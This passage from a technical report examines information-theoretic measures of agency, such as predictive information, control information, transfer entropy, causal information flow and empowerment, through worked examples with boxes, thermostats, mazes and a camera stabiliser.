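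The difference A* − A_0 can be negative. This happens when the system and the environment settle the next state jointly, as when a remembered meaning and a visible symbol together determine a turn. Ingel and colleagues explain why by splitting the information about the next internal state into parts. Some of it is unique to the present internal state, some is shared, meaning that either the internal state or the environment would supply it, and some is synergistic, meaning that it takes both. Then

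A* = unique + shared

A_0 = unique + synergistic

A* − A_0 = shared − synergistic

A value of zero could therefore mean that the system has no information about its environment, or that shared and synergistic information cancel out. *Autonomy* treats synergy as an unsolved problem even for an investigator who knows how all the parts interact, because neither the system nor the environment alone is responsible for it.

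In a second experiment, Ingel and colleagues trained a program with a memory to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols. They tested eleven probabilities of hiding the pattern, with thirty training runs for each. The more often they hid it, the larger the share of information about the next memory state that came under A_0 and not from the environment alone. Over the course of training, the correlation between shared information and the program's success was 0.92 when the pattern was hidden 90% of the time, but −0.07 when it was hidden only 10% of the time. This is roughly as expected, since a program that is nearly always shown the answer does not need to model the pattern. The result also fits Bertschinger's later summary of *Autonomy*, which describes autonomy and memory as closely related.

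### Prediction as a goal

"Predictive information" often refers to a different quantity, the mutual information between the past and the future of a single time series. William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby used the term this way in 2001. This report uses "past-future information" for that quantity. It involves no boundary, so it can be higher or lower than predictive information as defined here. The working box outputs a string of unrelated bits, so the past-future information of its outputs is 0, but its internal states give 1 bit about each output. A puppet that repeats the same dance all day has positive past-future information because its past movements help predict its future ones, but its predictive information is 0 because the wood inside it gives no information about those movements.

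Researchers also use past-future information as a drive, a quantity that a robot or program acts to increase. In 2008, Nihat Ay and colleagues connected it with exploratory behaviour in autonomous robots. Neither a monotonous stream of sensations nor pure noise has any past-future information, so a robot that acts to increase it should favour experience that is both varied and orderly.

Still (2009), in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*, applied a similar idea to learners whose actions shape what they observe. The learner tries to make its internal state and action together as informative as possible about its future observations, while keeping its model and policy simple. She showed that the best policy has to balance actions whose results match what the learner's internal state predicts, which she relates to control, against actions that push the world away from its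 average behaviour, which she relates to exploration. Exploration remains even when the best policy involves no randomness.

The learner's behaviour depends heavily on exactly what it maximises. Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, describe a world with two states. In the first, the learner's choice to stay or leave always works. In the second, it is equally likely to end up in either state, whatever it chooses. If the learner maximises only the information that the current state gives about the next, it stays in the reliable state forever and learns nothing more. If it maximises the information that the current state and its action together give about the next state, it leaves the reliable state a quarter of the time.

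Much of the theory of prediction leaves out actions, so it can't settle whether a good agent is one that predicts as much as possible. In *Agentic Information Theory*, for example, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) assume for the time being that their agent only observes.

Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, included actions and found that the agents that use energy most efficiently are not always those that predict best. In each round, their agent performs an action A_t, receives an observation S_t and has a memory M_t. The second law of thermodynamics limits the average energy that the agent can extract per round to

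H(A_t | M_t) − H(S_t | M_t),

in units of k_BT ln 2, the minimum energy cost of erasing one bit at temperature T. The agent gains if its memory predicts its observations, and it loses if its memory reveals its actions. If actions don't influence observations, the agent can have it both ways by predicting as well as possible while acting at random and forgetting what it did. If they do, predicting the next observation may require remembering the last action, and the two aims conflict.

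In one of their examples, action 0 always produces observation 0, and action 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that predicts as well as possible has to remember its action, so the first term is 0 and the agent can't extract any energy. An agent that chooses both actions equally often and forgets them extracts 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 units. The agent that extracts the most energy also forgets its actions, but it chooses action 0 about 71% of the time and extracts 0.272 units.

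This best agent has no memory, so its predictive information is 0. Its actions do have an effect, since each gives about 0.31 bits of information about the next observation. The two-score test would therefore class the agent as a noise source. Fiderer and colleagues call anything that receives observations and produces actions an agent, so this isn't a decisive objection to the test. But the result does mean that selection for energy efficiency will not reliably produce systems with high predictive information.

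### Noise depends on what the investigator records

Suppose a box's actions come from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed rule whose results look random. The box holds a whole number x between 0 and 15. At each step, it replaces x with the remainder when 5x + 3 is divided by 16, and it switches its output on if the new number is 8 or more. The generator goes through all sixteen numbers before it repeats, so the output is on half the time and H(A) is 1 bit.

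If the internal states M include x, the next action follows with certainty and the predictive information is 1 bit, the highest possible. If M covers only the rest of the box, the predictive information is 0, even though the mechanism and the behaviour are the same.

Recording most of the generator's state doesn't help either. x has four binary digits, and an investigator who records only the last three still gets a score of 0, because the two numbers that share those digits always lead to opposite outputs. The seed, the number from which the generator starts, doesn't help on its own because it stays the same throughout a recording. The investigator needs the current number, or the seed and a count of the steps. Practical generators have so many possible states that none is likely to occur twice in a recording, so even an investigator who recorded the full state could not discover how the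 state is connected to the output by counting cases, and would have to know the rule.

Whether something counts as noise therefore depends partly on the list of variables. A coin toss may be predictable from a detailed enough description of the thumb, but a longer list would not help with the radioactive rock. Adding variables to M can never lower the true predictive information, so a score that is high on an incomplete list will stay high on a fuller one. A score of zero may mean only that the investigator left out a relevant variable.

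An agent that randomises on purpose scores lower on this test if it gets its random bit late. Suppose two footballers want to be unpredictable when taking a penalty. One tosses a coin at breakfast and remembers the result. The other glances at the stadium clock just before the kick and shoots left if the number of seconds is even. Both are equally hard for the goalkeeper to predict, but a minute before the kick, the first player's internal state carries 1 bit of information about the direction and the second player's carries 0.

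A learner that Still and Precup call "clever random" does worse. In another two-state world, it can choose how strongly it tries to switch state. The best policy for making its observations predictable is to either stay for certain or switch for certain, with equal probability. If the learner chooses between these at the moment of acting, its predictive information is 0 and its control information is 1 bit, which puts it in the same cell as the coin-flipping box.

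Most agents that randomise do so only in some of their choices, so they keep much of their predictive information. Suppose a recording shows a footballer waiting half the time, shooting left a quarter of the time and shooting right a quarter of the time. The entropy of these actions is 1.5 bits, which is the maximum possible predictive information. If the player's internal state reveals whether a shot is coming but not its direction, the predictive information is 1 bit, or two thirds of that maximum.

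## From actions to the outside world: control information and empowerment

Knowing which way the footballer will shoot doesn't settle whether the shot affects anything. The second score, control information, is meant to measure that effect. It is I(A_t; E_{t+k} | E_t), the information the action provides about a later external state, given the present one. Conditioning on the present external state keeps the cockerel's crowing from counting as control over the sunrise. It also has a less obvious use, and it fails in some cases.

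### What a record can show

Suppose a button toggles a lamp, and somebody presses it at random in half of all steps. Someone who can't see the lamp learns nothing about its next state from a press, because it could have been on or off beforehand. The unconditioned quantity I(A_t; E_{t+1}) is therefore 0, even though the button controls the lamp completely. Control information is conditioned on the lamp's present state. Given that state, whether the button is pressed determines the next one, so the control information is 1 bit.

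The condition fails when the investigator's record of the present leaves out something relevant. Suppose a harbour café puts out a flag whenever the tide is rising. The record contains only the height of the water, which goes from low to middle to high, then back through middle to low. At middle height, the next reading is equally likely to be high or low, and the flag shows which it will be. Since half of the readings are at middle height, the flag gets 0.5 bits of control information over the sea.

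Knowing the previous height as well would solve this problem, because it shows whether the tide is rising. Thomas Schreiber's transfer entropy, which he introduced in 2000, conditions on the past in this way:

transfer entropy from A to E = I(A_t; E_{t+1} | E_t, E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−k+1})

Here k is the number of external states in the condition. With k = 1, this is control information at a lag of one step. With k = 2, the café's flag scores 0. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, say that k should ideally be infinite, although work with real data requires a finite k.

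Transfer entropy in this form considers only the latest action. If a lamp follows a box's random output two steps late, the latest action gives no information about the lamp's next state. Directed information includes all the earlier actions and adds up the results over a whole recording of n steps:

I(Aⁿ → Eⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; E_i | Eⁱ⁻¹), with i running from 1 to n

Aⁱ stands for the first i actions, and E_i for the external state that follows the i-th action. James Massey gave the formula in 1990, building on Hans Marko's work in the 1960s. According to *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026), Marko wanted to describe conversations mathematically, and he applied his measures to two monkeys. In one pattern, which he called "dictator", one monkey behaved less predictably than the other and passed it more information than it received in return.

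Directed information can also divide up the information that two sequences share:

I(Aⁿ; Eⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Eⁿ) + I(Eⁿ⁻¹ → Aⁿ)

The first term on the right measures information flowing from actions to the world, and the second measures information flowing from the world to actions. All the information is in the first term for the working box and its lamp, and in the second for the shop awning, which follows the weather but doesn't affect it.

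None of these formulas can correct for a cause that was not recorded. Suppose the air pressure falls on half of all days, at random, and a barometer's needle always shows the fall. It rains the next day with probability 0.9 after a fall and 0.1 otherwise. An investigator who records only the needle and the rain will find that the needle has 0.531 bits of control information over tomorrow's rain, the same as the working box's score for its lamp. Conditioning on past rain doesn't change this result, because past rain gives no information about today's pressure.

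Air pressure is part of the outside world, so a complete record of E_t would remove the error. But real records are never complete, and an investigator could make the same error if a hidden timetable governed both a system and its surroundings.

### Setting the action by hand

Pushing a barometer's needle doesn't make it rain. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) describes such interventions formally. The system is a list of equations, each giving one variable in terms of its causes. To set a variable, one deletes its equation and substitutes the chosen value for the variable in the others. Setting the needle deletes the equation that makes it depend on the pressure. The needle appears in no other equation, so the probability of rain stays the same.

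Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, turned this idea into a measure in bits. They compare it to tracking the water in a river by adding a dye that the river doesn't already contain. Writing E′ for the later external state, the information flow from an action to the outside is

I(A → E′) = Σ_a p(a) Σ_e′ p(e′ | do(a)) log₂ [ p(e′ | do(a)) / p̂(e′) ],

where p̂(e′) = Σ_a p(a) p(e′ | do(a)) is the average over all the actions. This is the mutual information that an experimenter would find by choosing the action at random, with the same frequencies as before, and so cutting it off from its usual causes. The barometer scores 0 and the working box keeps its 0.531 bits.

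For the thermostat in the draughty house, a record and an experiment give different results. In the log, the room is warm afterwards 40% of the time with the heater on and 60% with it off, so the heater seems to cool the room. The heater and the later temperature share 1 − h(0.4) = 0.029 bits. When somebody sets the heater by hand, the room is warm afterwards 65% of the time with it on and 35% with it off, and the information flow is 1 − h(0.35) = 0.066 bits.

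The measure also has a version in which the experimenter holds other variables Z fixed:

I(A → E′ | do(Z)) = Σ_z p(z) Σ_a p(a | do(z)) Σ_e′ p(e′ | do(a), do(z)) log₂ [ p(e′ | do(a), do(z)) / p̂(e′ | z) ]

Here p̂(e′ | z) is again the average over the actions, weighted by p(a | do(z)). Ay and Polani use this version to separate two cases that no record could tell apart. Imagine two lamps, one on and one off, which exchange states at every step. Each lamp might be copying the other, or each might be switching itself independently. The transfer entropy is 0 in both cases, because each lamp's own past already predicts its next state. The information flow is 1 bit if the lamps copy each other and 0 if they don't.

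So using a longer history can hide real influence as well as remove false influence. If a keeper lights a lighthouse lamp every evening, the transfer entropy from the keeper to the lamp is zero, because a long enough record of the lamp is already enough to predict when it will come on.

Lizier and Prokopenko measured the size of this effect in a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells that update together by a fixed rule. Under the rule they studied, rule 54, a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. The average transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits, given the neighbour's last 16 states. It rose to 0.193 bits when they also conditioned on the other cell that influences that neighbour. The information flow was 0.523 bits.

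Much of the difference came from regions where the cells repeat a regular pattern with a period of four steps. A cell with only two states couldn't produce this pattern alone, so its neighbours must be influencing it. But its own past predicts its next state almost perfectly, so knowing the neighbours' states adds almost nothing to the prediction. Transfer entropy was high mainly where a moving disturbance crossed the regular background. Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that the two measures measure different things, and they recommend using information flow first to find the causes, then transfer entropy to study what the system computes. Control information is meant to measure influence, so information flow suits the test for agency better than transfer entropy does.

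Information flow doesn't always require an experiment. Pearl's back-door adjustment calculates the effect of setting an action from observations alone:

p(e′ | do(a)) = Σ_u p(e′ | a, u) p(u)

The formula works if u contains nothing that the action influences and accounts for every common cause of the action and the outcome. In the draughty house, u is the present temperature. If the householder sometimes overrides the thermostat, the log will eventually contain all four combinations of temperature and heating, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.65 for "on", which matches the result of setting the heater by hand. Without overrides, we can't use the formula.

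*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that an experiment disturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the undisturbed system. An example from Ay and Polani's own paper supports this worry. Suppose two switches always agree because both copy a third, and a lamp copies the first switch. If an experimenter holds the second switch fixed, the information flow from the first switch to the lamp is 1 bit. Suppose the mechanism is then changed so that the lamp lights at random whenever the two switches disagree. They never disagree unless somebody interferes, so the lamp's natural behavior is the same as before. The information flow still falls to 0.31 bits, because it depends on what the lamp would do if the switches disagreed.

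Investigators should therefore report what the experiment held fixed. But this problem doesn't seem a good reason to go back to records alone, which can't distinguish something that only predicts an outcome, like a barometer, from something that causes it, like a button. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) adds that information flow is hard to state as the answer to a concise causal question. "How much warmer is the room if I turn the heater on?" has an answer in degrees, and an information flow of 0.066 bits can't be converted to degrees.

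### From actual influence to possible influence

If an experimenter in the draughty house holds the present temperature fixed while setting the heater, the information flow drops from 0.066 bits to 0, even though the heater still works. The formula weights each action by p(a | do(z)), which is how often the thermostat takes that action at that temperature. In a cold room, the thermostat always turns the heater on, so there is no second action to compare. Control information is 0 for the same reason.

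This weighting is the only place where the system's own behaviour enters the formula. Replacing it with whichever distribution of actions gives the highest result produces a channel capacity:

max over p(a) of I(A_t; E_{t+1} | E_t = e)

Averaged over the external states e, this can't be lower than the control information at lag one, as long as no hidden common cause has inflated the latter. One more change turns the capacity into empowerment, which is to measure the effect on what the system later senses instead of on the external state itself:

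empowerment in state e = max over p(a) of I(A_t; S_{t+1} | E_t = e)

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as the amount of influence an agent could have on the world, as far as the agent can perceive it. If an agent can do a hundred different things but always perceives the same result, its empowerment is zero. They describe the actions as independent of the system's state, as if the agent had free will. A hidden common cause therefore can't create empowerment, because choosing the actions freely cuts them off from their causes.

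Many effects take more than one action, so Klyubin and colleagues calculate the capacity for sequences. The n-step empowerment is

max over p(a_t, …, a_{t+n−1}) of I(A_t, …, A_{t+n−1}; S_{t+n} | E_t = e).

The maximum covers every way of choosing complete sequences in advance, and the result counts only what the system senses at the end.

Their first example is an agent on an endless square grid that senses its own position and can step in four directions or stay where it is. Nothing is random, so its empowerment over n steps is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in n steps. There are 4d cells at a distance of exactly d steps, so the agent can reach 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for one step and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits for two. There are 25 possible sequences of two actions, but they reach only 13 cells because many of them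 end in the same cell.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid and calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps, which is 5.93 bits on the empty grid. Near a fixed box, it falls to as little as 5.86 bits because the box makes a few cells unreachable. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent moves the box just as far whether or not it can sense the box, so control information could include influence on an unsensed box, which empowerment leaves out.

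When actions have uncertain results, or several actions have the same result, somebody has to search for the best distribution. The usual method for a finite number of actions and readings is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all the actions.
2. Work out the overall probability p(s) of each sensor reading s.
3. For each action, calculate how distinctive its results are: d(a) = Σ_s p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ].
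4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every action still in use has nearly the same d(a) and no other action has a higher one. That value is the capacity.

When the grid agent is in a walled corner, two of its moves run into walls, so three of its five actions leave it where it is and the other two lead to different cells. If all five actions are equally probable, it stays put three fifths of the time, and the mutual information is 1.37 bits. The three actions that leave it in place have d = log₂(5/3) = 0.74, and the two that move it have d = log₂ 5 = 2.32. Step 4 changes the probabilities from one fifth each to one ninth for each of the three and one third for each of the two. All three outcomes are now equally likely, every d(a) is log₂ 3 = 1.585, and the calculation finishes after one round.

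The draughty house takes more rounds because its results are uncertain. In a cold room, turning the heater on half the time gives 0.0913 bits. The algorithm slowly shifts this share towards 46%, which gives 0.0918 bits. A warm room gives the same result, so the thermostat's empowerment is about 0.092 bits whatever the temperature, while its control information is 0.

If actions and sensor readings are continuous, the capacity is infinite unless there is noise and a limit on the strength of the actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, therefore approximate the effect of actions on sensors as linear with Gaussian noise. They simulated two discs moving on a plane, trying 625 sequences of four turns for the first disc, ten times each. The first disc lost a lot of empowerment when it was likely to collide with a second disc that moved unpredictably, but not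 when the second disc moved in a straight line or stayed still. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend the approximation to larger groups by treating the other agents' actions as interference.

These examples show how far empowerment has moved from control information:

| | Control information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
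| Which actions count | Those the system takes, as often as it takes them | The best mixture of those it could take |
| What they influence | External states | The system's own later sensor readings |
| What it is a property of | Behaviour | Situation and body |
| Thermostat in the draughty house | 0 bits | 0.092 bits |
| Working box, which has no sensors | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Working box with a sensor on its lamp | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

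Each situation has its own empowerment, so one can compare the empowerment of the situations that different actions lead to. Some researchers use empowerment as a drive in this way. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares it with two other drives.

Effective empowerment is much closer to control information. It drops the maximum and uses the system's actual policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define it by averaging over all lags, with less weight on later ones. In the notation used here,

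effective empowerment = Σ_k (1 − γ)γᵏ I(A_t; E_{t+k} | E_t),

where k runs upwards from 0 and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far ahead the measure looks. Each term is the control information at one lag. Song and colleagues also use the underlying state of the environment and not the system's sensor readings, so effective empowerment differs from control information only in averaging over lags.

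Averaging over lags removes the need to guess the right one, but it dilutes an influence that appears at only one lag. The working box affects its lamp only at a lag of one step, so its effective empowerment is (1 − γ)γ × 0.531 bits, which reaches its maximum of 0.133 bits when γ is 0.5.

Effective empowerment, like control information, can't exceed the entropy of the action. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) puts this limit to practical use. If an assistant can predict what a person is about to write, that text has low entropy, so writing it can't give the person much influence over what follows. The assistant can therefore write the predictable part and leave the rest to the person.

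### Three values in a maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using empowerment to grade agency, and illustrate this with a small T-shaped maze. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue. One arm ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock, and each arm is equally likely to hold the cheese. The cue shows an arrow pointing to the cheese. An agent that enters either arm is trapped there and keeps observing whatever it first found.

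Before the agent has done anything, its empowerment is 1 bit. Going left and going right have the same expected result, cheese or shock with equal probability, so they count as one action. Visiting the cue always produces an arrow, so it counts as a second, and log₂ 2 = 1. After the agent has seen the arrow, it expects cheese from one arm, a shock from the other and the same arrow again from the cue. All three actions now have different results, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. In a trap, every action produces the same observation, so the empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

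Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, low and high agency. They suggest that a system with no empowerment responds only to physical constraints, while one with high empowerment has to be governed through its preferences. The maze gives this little support, because the three values belong to one agent at different moments, and it can go from the middle value to either of the others in a single move. Its beliefs, its preferences and how it chooses actions may be the same throughout. The analysis therefore grades the agent's situations, as expected of a measure that doesn't depend on behaviour.

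The increase from 1 to 1.585 bits also depends on whose knowledge the calculation uses, because the cue changes only what the agent knows, not the possible effects of its actions on the maze. Wilson and colleagues distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent expects. They make the two coincide by giving the agent correct beliefs about how the maze works, but the agent doesn't know where the cheese is. Someone who did know would expect three different results and calculate 1.585 bits even before the cue. Control information conditions on the external state E_t, which includes the position of the cheese, and this conditioning would remove the increase.

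The choice of observations matters just as much. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position. All three actions then have different results before the cue, so the empowerment is already at its maximum. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about, such as cheese and shocks. That seems sensible for an agent whose preferences are written in its program, but it isn't an option in a test for unknown agents, because the main reason for using information was to avoid having to know what a system wants.

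They also distinguish potential empowerment, which allows any choice of actions, from actual empowerment, which takes into account what the agent's preferences lead it to choose. A footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball almost anywhere, but someone who wants to score has only one option. In the maze, an agent that loves cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is always 0. Wilson and colleagues consider actual empowerment too narrow for their purpose and use potential empowerment.

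Control information has the same problem because it depends on what the system actually does. The position of the cheese determines everything the cheese-lover will do, so its control information is 0 once that position is known. An agent that chose its first move at random, with equal probabilities, would score 1.585 bits on that move, even though it would usually end up in a trap without seeing the cue.

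### Whether empowerment can detect agents

Potential empowerment doesn't penalise the cheese-lover for being consistent, so it may look like a better second half for the test. But it can't be calculated without a list of actions. Klyubin and colleagues say it applies to any apparatus of sensors and actuators, and they assume the apparatus is already there.

Suppose we describe a stone as having a sensor for its position and an actuator that can move it one cell in any of four directions or leave it where it is. An experimenter finds the effect of each action by setting it from outside, which here means picking the stone up and moving it. The five actions lead to five different positions, so the stone's empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, the same as that of the agent on the open grid. The stone has never used its actuator, but empowerment is a maximum over all possible choices of actions and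 doesn't depend on how often the system takes them. The stone's control information is still 0 because it never moves on its own.

The stone can't really move itself, so the actuator is imaginary and shouldn't count. But the empowerment calculation doesn't include this fact, because it leaves out the link from internal states to actions. Before counting the actuator, one would have to establish that something inside the stone can set the supposed action.

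One could instead derive the actions from the dynamics, using Biehl and Polani's rule that internal states count as different actions if they affect the outside differently. This removes the imaginary actuator, but the stone still has at least two actions, because a warm core heats the surrounding air and a cold one doesn't. Suppose the stone's surface counts as its sensor, and an experimenter heats or cools the core. If they can still tell from the surface an hour later which they did, the stone's empowerment is close to 1 bit.

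Even when the actuators are real and intended for use, empowerment doesn't show whether anything is choosing between them. The coin-flipping box with a sensor on its lamp has an empowerment of 0.531 bits, the same as the working box with that sensor. A parked car has the same empowerment with or without a driver, provided the calculation treats its pedals and steering wheel as its actions and its cameras as its sensors. With a driver inside the boundary, the internal states would give information about when the wheel will turn. In an empty car the wheel never turns, so both of the original scores are 0.

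## When the two scores mislead: separate channels and successful regulation

The empty car's two zeros are accurate, but two other kinds of system get misleading scores. A machine can score well on both measures even though nothing inside it influences the outside world. A regulator that works perfectly can have a control information of 0, even though its surroundings would be very different without it.

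### Two outputs that never meet

Suppose a box has a dial on its lid and a cable to a lamp. At each step, the dial shows a random bit that the box stored one step earlier, and the cable carries the result of a fresh coin toss. The lamp always copies the cable, and the dial affects nothing outside. The action consists of both outputs, so its entropy is 2 bits. The stored bit determines the dial, so the predictive information is 1 bit. The cable determines the lamp, so the control information is also 1 bit. Yet the stored bit has no influence on the lamp. (This example is invented. The scores calculated for it, and for the regulator below, are new and do not come from the literature.)

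This box passes under every rule for combining the two scores. The minimum and product of its two scores are both 1, nearly twice the working box's 0.531. A train passenger who is reading silently and has the hiccups is roughly similar. What she has just read determines where her eyes go next, but only the hiccups affect the other passengers.

The missing quantity is through-information, I(M_t; E_{t+k}), the mutual information between the internal states and later external states. The lag k has to be long enough for the internal state to affect the action and the action to affect the world, which takes two steps in the lamp examples. For the box with the dial, through-information is 0.

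The two scores do set limits on through-information. Write M for the internal state, A for the action that follows it and E′ for the external state that follows the action. Suppose M affects E′ only through A, and nothing else influences both. Then M tells nothing more about E′ once A is known, so I(M;E′|A) = 0. There are two ways to split up what M tells about A and E′ together:

I(M;A) + I(M;E′|A) = I(M;E′) + I(M;A|E′)

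The second term is 0, which leaves

I(M;E′) = I(M;A) − I(M;A|E′).

The term being subtracted can't be negative, so through-information can't exceed I(M;A). The same argument with M and E′ swapped shows that it can't exceed I(A;E′) either. This result is called the data-processing inequality. For a lower limit, note that M can't remove more uncertainty about the action than is left once E′ is known, which is H(A) − I(A;E′). Therefore

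I(M;A) + I(A;E′) − H(A) ≤ I(M;E′) ≤ the smaller of I(M;A) and I(A;E′).

| System | Lower limit (bits) | Through-information (bits) | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working box | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Working box with a 10% slip | 0.062 | 0.320 | 0.531 |
| Coin-flipping box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box with the cable cut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box with dial and cable | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the slipping box, the contact and the lamp each fail independently one time in ten. The lamp disagrees with the stored bit when exactly one of them fails, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the through-information is 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits. The lower limit is 0.531 + 0.531 − 1 = 0.062 bits because it is calculated for the least possible overlap between what the stored bit determines and what reaches the lamp.

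Dividing the lower limit by H(A) shows that if the two scores, as fractions of H(A), add up to more than 1, some of the information must get through. Requiring both fractions to be above one half is therefore enough to exclude separate channels. Both fractions are exactly one half for the box with the dial, so it narrowly fails. This standard is demanding for an animal, because most of its movements don't affect the few external variables recorded.

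The lower limit holds only if neither score is conditioned on anything, but control information is normally conditioned on the present external state. Suppose a box's stored bit determines whether the box presses a button that toggles a lamp. The predictive information, the control information and H(A) are each 1 bit, so the formula gives a lower limit of 1 bit for the through-information. The actual value is 0, because knowing the stored bit lets us predict whether the lamp will change but not whether it will be on. Conditioning all the quantities on the lamp's present state restores both limits and raises the through-information to 1 bit.

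Conditioning also removes some false positives. The correctly set calendars carry 2 bits of information about next season without affecting it, but they add none once we know the present season.

### A stabiliser that hides its own work

Suppose a photographer's hand jerks a camera left or right with equal probability at every step. A stabiliser stores the direction D in its memory M and applies the correction A for that direction, but with probability e it applies the opposite correction. The picture is Z = D XOR A, which is 0 (sharp) when the correction matches the jerk and 1 (blurred) when it doesn't.

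The memory leaves an uncertainty of h(e) about the correction, so the predictive information is 1 − h(e). Control information is conditioned on the present external state, which here is the jerk. Given the jerk, the state of the picture depends only on the stabiliser's correction, so the control information equals the remaining uncertainty about the correction, h(e).

| Measured from a record (bits) | Never wrong | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong half the time |
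|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive information | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Control information | 0 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Through-information | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect stabiliser gets the same scores as the box with the cable cut, although half the pictures would be blurred without the stabiliser. A stabiliser that corrects at random gets the maximum score for control information, although it helps no more than one that always corrects to the left. The lower of the two scores is highest when h(e) is 0.5, at an error rate of about 11%. A search that ranked candidate agents by their lower score would therefore rank a stabiliser that blurs one picture in nine above one that blurs none.

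Through-information doesn't help. The memory contains only the direction of the jerk, which gives no information about whether the correction will be wrong.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, found the same pattern in simulated control systems. In the simplest one, a controller keeps a variable P close to zero by adjusting its output O. A slowly varying disturbance D also acts on P, so P = O + D. Over a thousand simulated seconds, D varied about 23 times as much as P. The correlation between O and P was 0.002, even though O directly affects P. O and D had a correlation of −0.999, although they affect each other only through P, if at all. Running the simulation longer or changing the controller's settings doesn't produce a correlation between O and P. Kennaway points out that in such a system, any variation left in P measures how badly the controller performs.

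Kennaway accepts that mutual information can reveal some connections that correlation misses. In his simulation, an investigator who had recorded the disturbance exactly could add it to the output and get P. But when a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unrecorded, the correlation between P and this sum fell from 1 to 0.132, because the unrecorded part was about seven times as large as the variation that the controller had left in P. So the better a regulator works, the more complete a record has to be to show its effect.

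### How much uncertainty a regulator can remove

A theorem about feedback helps explain why control information falls as regulation improves. Touchette and Lloyd first stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and later gave a more detailed proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*.

Let X be the state of a system before a controller acts, C the controller's choice and X′ the state afterwards. The controller removes H(X) − H(X′) bits of uncertainty. If it chooses without any information about X, it is an open-loop controller, like a sprinkler on a timer. If its choice depends on X, it is a closed-loop controller, like a sprinkler that checks the soil. The theorem states that

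H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the most uncertainty that any open-loop choice could remove, whatever the probabilities of the starting states. Each bit of information about the system therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones:

1. Take only the cases in which the controller chose a particular action c. In those cases, it does exactly what an open-loop controller that always chose c would do, except that the starting states now have the probabilities p(x|c).
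2. The action can't remove more than ΔH_open in those cases, so H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open.
3. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
4. Ignoring the controller's choice can't reduce the uncertainty, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
5. Therefore H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open, and H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C).

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a circuit that works like the camera stabiliser, with a sensor that errs with probability e. In the stabiliser, X is the jerk, C is the correction and X′ is the picture. Always applying the same correction leaves half the pictures blurred, so ΔH_open is 0. Under the theorem, the stabiliser can therefore remove at most I(D;A) = 1 − h(e) bits of entropy. It removes exactly that much, because the jerk has an entropy of 1 bit and the picture has an entropy of h(e) bits.

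The stabiliser's predictive information is the uncertainty it removes, and its control information is the uncertainty it leaves. Together they equal the 1 bit of uncertainty that the jerk introduced. A stabiliser that succeeds completely leaves no uncertainty, so its control information in the record is 0.

Touchette and Lloyd also prove that, if every action removes the same amount of uncertainty in both kinds of control, a closed-loop controller makes full use of its information exactly when I(X′;C) = 0, meaning that its choice gives no information about the result. Suppose a machine uses a camera to slide parcels back towards the centre of a conveyor belt. The camera's errors are typically as large as the parcels' offsets, and both the errors and the offsets follow a bell curve, so the camera provides 0.5 bits of information about each offset. If the machine moves each parcel by the full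 distance that the camera reports, it replaces the original offset with the camera's error. This removes no uncertainty, but the machine's movements give 0.5 bits of information about where the parcels end up. If it moves each parcel by half that distance, it removes 0.5 bits of uncertainty, the most possible, and its movements give no information about where the parcels end up.

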